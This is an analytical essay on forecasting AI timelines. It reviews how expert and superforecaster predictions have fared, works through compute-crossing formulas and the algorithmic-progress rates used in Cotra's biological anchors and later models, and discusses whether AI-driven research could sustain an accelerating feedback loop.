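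Brooks estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether generative AI might shorten these periods, he replied that people always mistakenly think their own time is different.

That reply is too hasty for products that run on devices people already own. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release. Brooks has a stronger case for machines that someone has to build, license, clean and repair. But even here, he writes in his scorecard that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years.

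### How expert forecasts have fared

About a year before his essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, the panel offered two answers, a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored 50 to 60 per cent.

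Both forecasts seem to have been right for those two years. Language models reached about 90 per cent accuracy on Winograd schemas in 2019. Robots have since loaded and unloaded dishwashers in demonstrations, but Brooks wrote in January 2026 that companies' plans for humanoid robots in customers' homes all involved a person operating them remotely. Experts had been similarly confident in the two forecasts, but the tasks turned out to be many years apart.

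Longer forecasts can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for a paper published in 2017. One group's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A separate group was asked when machines could do every occupation, and its combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the second group may have felt obliged to choose a later date for "all occupations" because they had first given dates for a series of individual occupations.

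Better evidence comes from forecasts with dates that have passed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened in AI:

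| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about some physical technologies. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

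Experts surveyed in late 2025 again gave low forecasts for AI progress. The median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

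GPT-5.2's score of 33 per cent is weak evidence of how far models had advanced. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the score means five correct answers. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. With so few problems, a model that scores 33 per cent could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. The test's problems also change over time. Even so, the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, because the question asked only for the highest score.

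Firmer evidence in the same direction comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It asked how long METR's time horizon for software tasks, measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50, would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Almost all the progress that experts expected by December had happened with more than seven months to go.

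Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows the same split between kinds of task. It checks ten of the writer's January predictions against events up to 13 August. The writer, who used AI models to help with the scoring, judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, with several AI systems getting full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. But nobody had reported an AI system organising a wedding for 100 guests on its own, which the writer attributed to the systems' poor reliability and judgement, and it was unclear whether one had managed even a child's birthday party. The writer also warns that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

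These errors don't show why forecasters went wrong or how far to move a forecast for AGI. Some forecasters may have relied on how hard the work felt, and others may have been cautious for different reasons. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work, with running costs no more than five times what those professionals cost. That is far more demanding than a high score on a programming test. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views about long-term risks, so short-term scores are not yet a guide to whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust.

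## How should falling costs enter a timeline forecast?

A common way to forecast when a capability will first be achieved, without relying on how hard the work feels, is to estimate how much training compute it would take with today's methods and work out when the largest training run anyone can afford will be big enough. The date depends heavily on how fast better methods reduce the compute required. The best-known forecast of this kind was probably more than a decade too late because it put that rate too low, while using a rate that measures something else can make a forecast much too early.

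### The crossing date

Suppose better methods cut the compute a capability needs by a factor g each year, while the largest training run grows by a factor b. The gap is the requirement divided by the size of the largest run today. It shrinks by a factor of g × b each year, so the two meet after

years = ln(gap) / ln(g × b)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. With b at 4 and a thousandfold gap, the waits are:

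| Yearly fall in the requirement, g | Years until the capability is affordable |
|---|---|
| 1 (methods do not improve) | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 |

Raising g from 1 to 3 shortens the wait by 2.2 years, but raising it from 3 to 10 shortens it by only another 0.9. The effect is limited because the growing budget closes part of the gap anyway, and because the wait depends on the logarithm of the rate.

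The formula's main assumption is that the requirement is known, which it isn't for a capability that doesn't exist yet. With g at 3 and b at 4, each tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by 11 months, so an estimate that could be off by a factor of 1,000 either way could put the date almost three years too early or too late.

The formula also assumes that enough compute is all a developer needs. It gives a date for a robot hand as good as a human one even if the real obstacle is a lack of recorded touch data. Conversely, if somebody finds a very different method that needs far less compute, the capability will arrive before the crossing date.

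Finally, b may not stay at 4. If computation per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year, spending on the largest run has to triple every year to keep b at 4. If the largest run stops growing after two years, the 2.8-year wait at g = 3 becomes 3.8 years. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on this growth, and cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

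### One rate for arrival, another for access

A forecast of when a capability will first appear should use the rate of frontier progress, while a forecast of when others will be able to train it themselves should use the rate of catch-up progress. Followers can often train on the outputs of the leader's model, but the first developer has no such model to learn from.

The distinction is a little less clear in practice, because a company can distil from its own models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, a larger model. But OpenAI would still have had to pay to develop GPT-4.5 first.

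Nobody has measured frontier progress well. The statistical estimates of 3×, 3.5× and 6× a year probably come closest, since they rely less on small models that copied larger ones. A forecaster could reasonably start from 3× a year and try 6× as an alternative.

If the forecaster reads in the title of MIRI's analysis that algorithmic progress "might actually be 60× per year" and uses 60 as g, the wait drops from 2.8 years to 1.3 for a thousandfold gap, and from 5.6 years to 2.5 for a millionfold gap. But the 60× in the title is for catch-up progress, and Scher expected only about 20× per year even for that.

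Suppose that at the start of 2027 the largest training run costs $1 billion and some capability needs 1,000 times as much compute. With g at 3 and b at 4, the capability arrives in about October 2029. By then the largest run uses 47 times as much compute as in 2027, and chips give about twice as much compute per dollar, so the run costs about $23 billion.

When could a company with $10 million for a final run train the same thing? The cost has to fall by a factor of about 2,300. If catch-up progress is 10 a year and computation per dollar grows by 30 per cent, the cost falls 13-fold a year:

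ln(2,300) / ln(13) = 3.0 years

That gives October 2032. With a catch-up rate of 3, the date would be mid-2035, and with a rate of 60 it would be mid-2031. A forecaster who also used 60 to predict when the capability would first be achieved would expect it in April 2028, a year and a half too early.

Most people will never train the model, so for them the relevant date is when they can afford to use it. Suppose most buyers would pay up to $10 per task. If the first developer sells access at $1,000 per task in October 2029 and the price falls tenfold each year, it would reach $10 by late 2031. Wide use would then begin a year before the smaller company could train its own version.

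### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast built on a crossing date, in this case the date when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's article *Biological Anchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much, and then adjusted the result for better methods. She weighted several such anchors, including one based on the computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history, and compared the requirement with projected budgets. Her central date was in the early 2050s.

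Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the report's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra's figures for spending and the price of computation held up well, but her figure for how fast better methods would reduce the compute requirement did not. She expected the requirement to fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated 3.0. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold.

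The crossing formula shows how much that one number matters. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-3 in 2020:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 (Cotra's inputs) | 21.6 years |
| 8.3 (the same, with methods improving 3-fold a year) | 13.1 years |
| 10.7 (all of Epoch AI's inputs) | 11.7 years |

These dates are not Cotra's, because her full calculation spread probability over many possible requirements. But correcting the rate for better methods accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the dates in the first and last rows.

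Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the forecast. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a halving time of 16 months (a factor of 1.7 a year). She also had a summary of older work on six kinds of algorithm, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than the AlexNet study suggested, for two reasons. Researchers can directly reduce the cost of reaching a clear benchmark, but not the cost of training a transformative model that doesn't exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and motor control.

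Those reasons were sensible, but the starting figure was poor. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* points out that the AlexNet result depends on the accuracy level chosen. Old designs soon reach an easy level when given more compute, so better methods seem to matter little, but an old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly everything. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. Alexander gives much the same explanation for Cotra's error.

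The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval around Epoch AI's threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. In the simple calculation above, 1.5 gives a date of 2036 and 64 gives 2025. Since 2025 has passed without transformative AI, either methods improved more slowly than the top of the interval implies or the distance was greater than twelve orders of magnitude.

Critics at the time attacked other parts of the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that its elaborate calculation rested on one or two guesses, mainly that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that the evidence on algorithmic progress was thin. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had made the result overconfident by entering rates such as algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges. Hobbhahn's objection seems the most useful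 to other forecasters. According to Alexander, the forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those people now consider most likely, and a wide range for g would have raised that chance.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He expected some new method to make the compute estimates irrelevant, and thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that he was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made, including some about how her compute estimates relate to an overall view of timelines. This is a fair point about any crossing date, which is only one input to a forecast. No new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared so far, but his conclusion that 2050 was too late looks right.

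### Later forecasts

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts its estimate of the same term from the rate of progress in computer vision, a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80 per cent interval from 1.8 to 6.0. It then applies a separate multiplier, because progress towards transformative models may be faster or slower than in vision. Cotra made that adjustment by judgement inside a single number, whereas users of this model can change the multiplier and see how the forecast changes.

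Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, also from Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's slow rate but no longer assumed that progress happens at a fixed speed. In his model, AI gradually takes over research and other work before it can do all of it, which speeds up improvements in methods and chips, and growth in spending. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox later put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

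Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak support for the date, since current opinion could be wrong and AGI has not arrived, so neither can be checked yet. However, the rerun shows that replacing outdated inputs moved the date more than adding feedback from AI research had.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on METR's time horizon. Its December 2025 model extrapolates the relationship between the horizon and effective compute to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding, and accounts for automation speeding up research along the way. The model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than that of the group's previous model, mainly because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

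This kind of forecast also estimates when a trend will reach a required level, but it measures task length instead of operations. The required level is again a guess. Alexander reports that the group put the horizon at which AI could seriously begin to improve itself somewhere between a few weeks and a few months, and cautions that METR's scale may not translate neatly into real work. Suppose the horizon is now 10 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours, about four doublings away. At METR's doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, reaching the target would take 26 months. At its figure of 131 days for the period since 2023, it would take 17 months. Updating the trend can therefore move the date considerably, even without new information about the target.

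### When g depends on b

g and b, which we have treated separately so far, may not be independent. If many of the best methods save more compute in larger runs, part of g comes from b, and a slowdown in compute growth will also slow measured algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and list *AI 2027* among the forecasts that assume efficiency improves smoothly regardless of compute.

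Their experiments give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Suppose that this also holds for g as a whole:

g = h × b^0.38

where h is the progress that would continue without larger runs, and 0.38 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.4. If g is 3 when b is 4, then h is 1.8. The waits for a thousandfold gap are then:

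| Yearly growth of the largest run, b | Wait if g stays at 3 | Wait if g depends on b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 (no growth) | 6.3 years | 12.1 years |

The exponent comes from one design change measured in small models, so the last column is an illustration rather than an estimate. A forecaster can ignore the question while compute keeps growing as before, but it matters a lot in any scenario where chips, power or regulation limit that growth.

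An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues takes the idea to its extreme. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. The extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. If T then doubles to 200 with A at 1,000, capability rises to 40,000, because developers can use better methods they already had. Somebody who assumed the first formula would expect capability only to double, and would credit the other doubling to new research.

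Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why progress might continue without more compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scales doesn't rule it out, since the leading companies had little reason to work on small runs. But nobody has shown that the search would succeed, and a forecaster who expects rapid progress on fixed compute is assuming that it would.

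The measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline, so the gap and g need the same baseline. If the thousandfold gap is measured against today's methods, g should include only improvements on those methods. The growing advantage over an LSTM is already reflected in what today's methods can do, so counting it again in g would make the forecast date too early.

### When AI does the research

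AI systems now help improve AI, which could make g rise over time. Suppose that after one year they double the speed at which methods improve, so the requirement falls 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold. With b still at 4, the thousandfold gap closes in 2.2 years instead of 2.8. In an August 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. If growth sped up that much immediately, the gap would close in 11 months.

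Whether such a speed-up can sustain itself depends on what kind of improvement feeds back into research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research work a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already handle, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If running an AI researcher becomes ten times cheaper, a company can run ten times as many copies, but they can still do only the same tasks. Similarly, Tadepalli argues, no number of first-year computer-science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

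Cheap copies soon run into the tasks that only people can do. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, so that every task is indispensable in a fixed proportion, and people still have to do half the tasks, output can only double. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61 it can rise about sixfold. Either way there is a ceiling, and only greater capability raises it.

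Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason, which is that compute limits the total amount of work AI can do. If the available compute does the work of 100 researchers, letting AI do more kinds of task only divides that work among more tasks. AI and 100 human researchers together can never do more than the work of 200.

Research also gets harder as people find the easy improvements. Tadepalli therefore asks whether each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles efficiency, and whether it also at least doubles the ceiling. A self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute requires both. The first ratio compares two growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

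efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 means the compute needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the 0.86 means research staff grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. Capability returns are 3.45, above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect only how much published estimates disagree. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing its rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. One of his four sources for that rate is the scale-independent gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study, which give only 0.09. Using that source alone would reduce the efficiency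 returns to about 0.1.

The figure for capability seems too generous. Tadepalli had no list of research tasks, so he ranked tasks by how long they take a person and assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. At that rate, AI that could do half of all research work would do 97 per cent after three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace. But some short tasks may stay hard, such as judging which of two ideas deserves a large experiment. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may limit progress however many AI researchers there are. Nor does he include the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to try.

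Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that figure, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is probably getting stronger.

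The two papers are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while Tadepalli's conditions concern where it leads in the long run if present trends continue.

Like an arrival date, the 15 per cent threshold depends on the rate chosen. It assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and that research effort also triples. If methods improved 10-fold a year, which is Ho's figure, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. But Ho's figure is based largely on how fast developers reproduce existing capabilities, so it probably overstates what research adds at the frontier. Ho expects limits on compute to prevent the most extreme outcomes, though he gives about a 15 per cent chance to five orders of magnitude of progress in a year.

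An extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model adds a separate feedback loop through cheaper inference. Better AI finds ways to run AI more cheaply, and the extra copies then look for better training methods. In principle, this loop could make up the difference when the main one is too weak on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think it is weak at present, because the agents in METR's speed-contest experiments stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Running more copies helps little once the agents have found the easy improvements.

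### A procedure for forecasters

1. Name the cost and who has to pay it. "A $10 million final training run" can have a date, but "cheap" cannot. For a first arrival, include the experiments. In the example above, the final run costs $23 billion in 2029. If final runs still make up between a tenth and a quarter of research computing, the developer needs a total of roughly $90 billion to $230 billion, which may be a reason to lower b.
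2. Choose the rate that fits the question. Use frontier progress for a first arrival, catch-up progress for when others can train the same thing, and the falling price per task for when people can afford to use it. State the requirement and the rate relative to the same methods.
3. Count hardware once. If b measures growth in operations, it already includes better chips. Multiplying by another 1.3 for hardware brings a thousandfold crossing forward by three months and Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude by about a year. When working out a cost in dollars, on the other hand, the forecaster has to include the falling price of computation.
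4. Use ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the gap is between 100 and 100,000, b is between 2 and 5, and g is between 1.5 and 6. The middle values, on a logarithmic scale, give 3.6 years, but the extremes give 1.4 and 10.5. Drawing many combinations at random shows how likely the dates in between are. Low values of b should usually go with low values of g.
5. Add time for reliability and deployment. Suppose the task length at which a system succeeds 80 per cent of the time is a fifth of the length at which it succeeds half the time. If both double every 131 days, the more reliable version of a capability arrives ten months later. Machines such as driverless taxis need a longer allowance, for both reliability and deployment.
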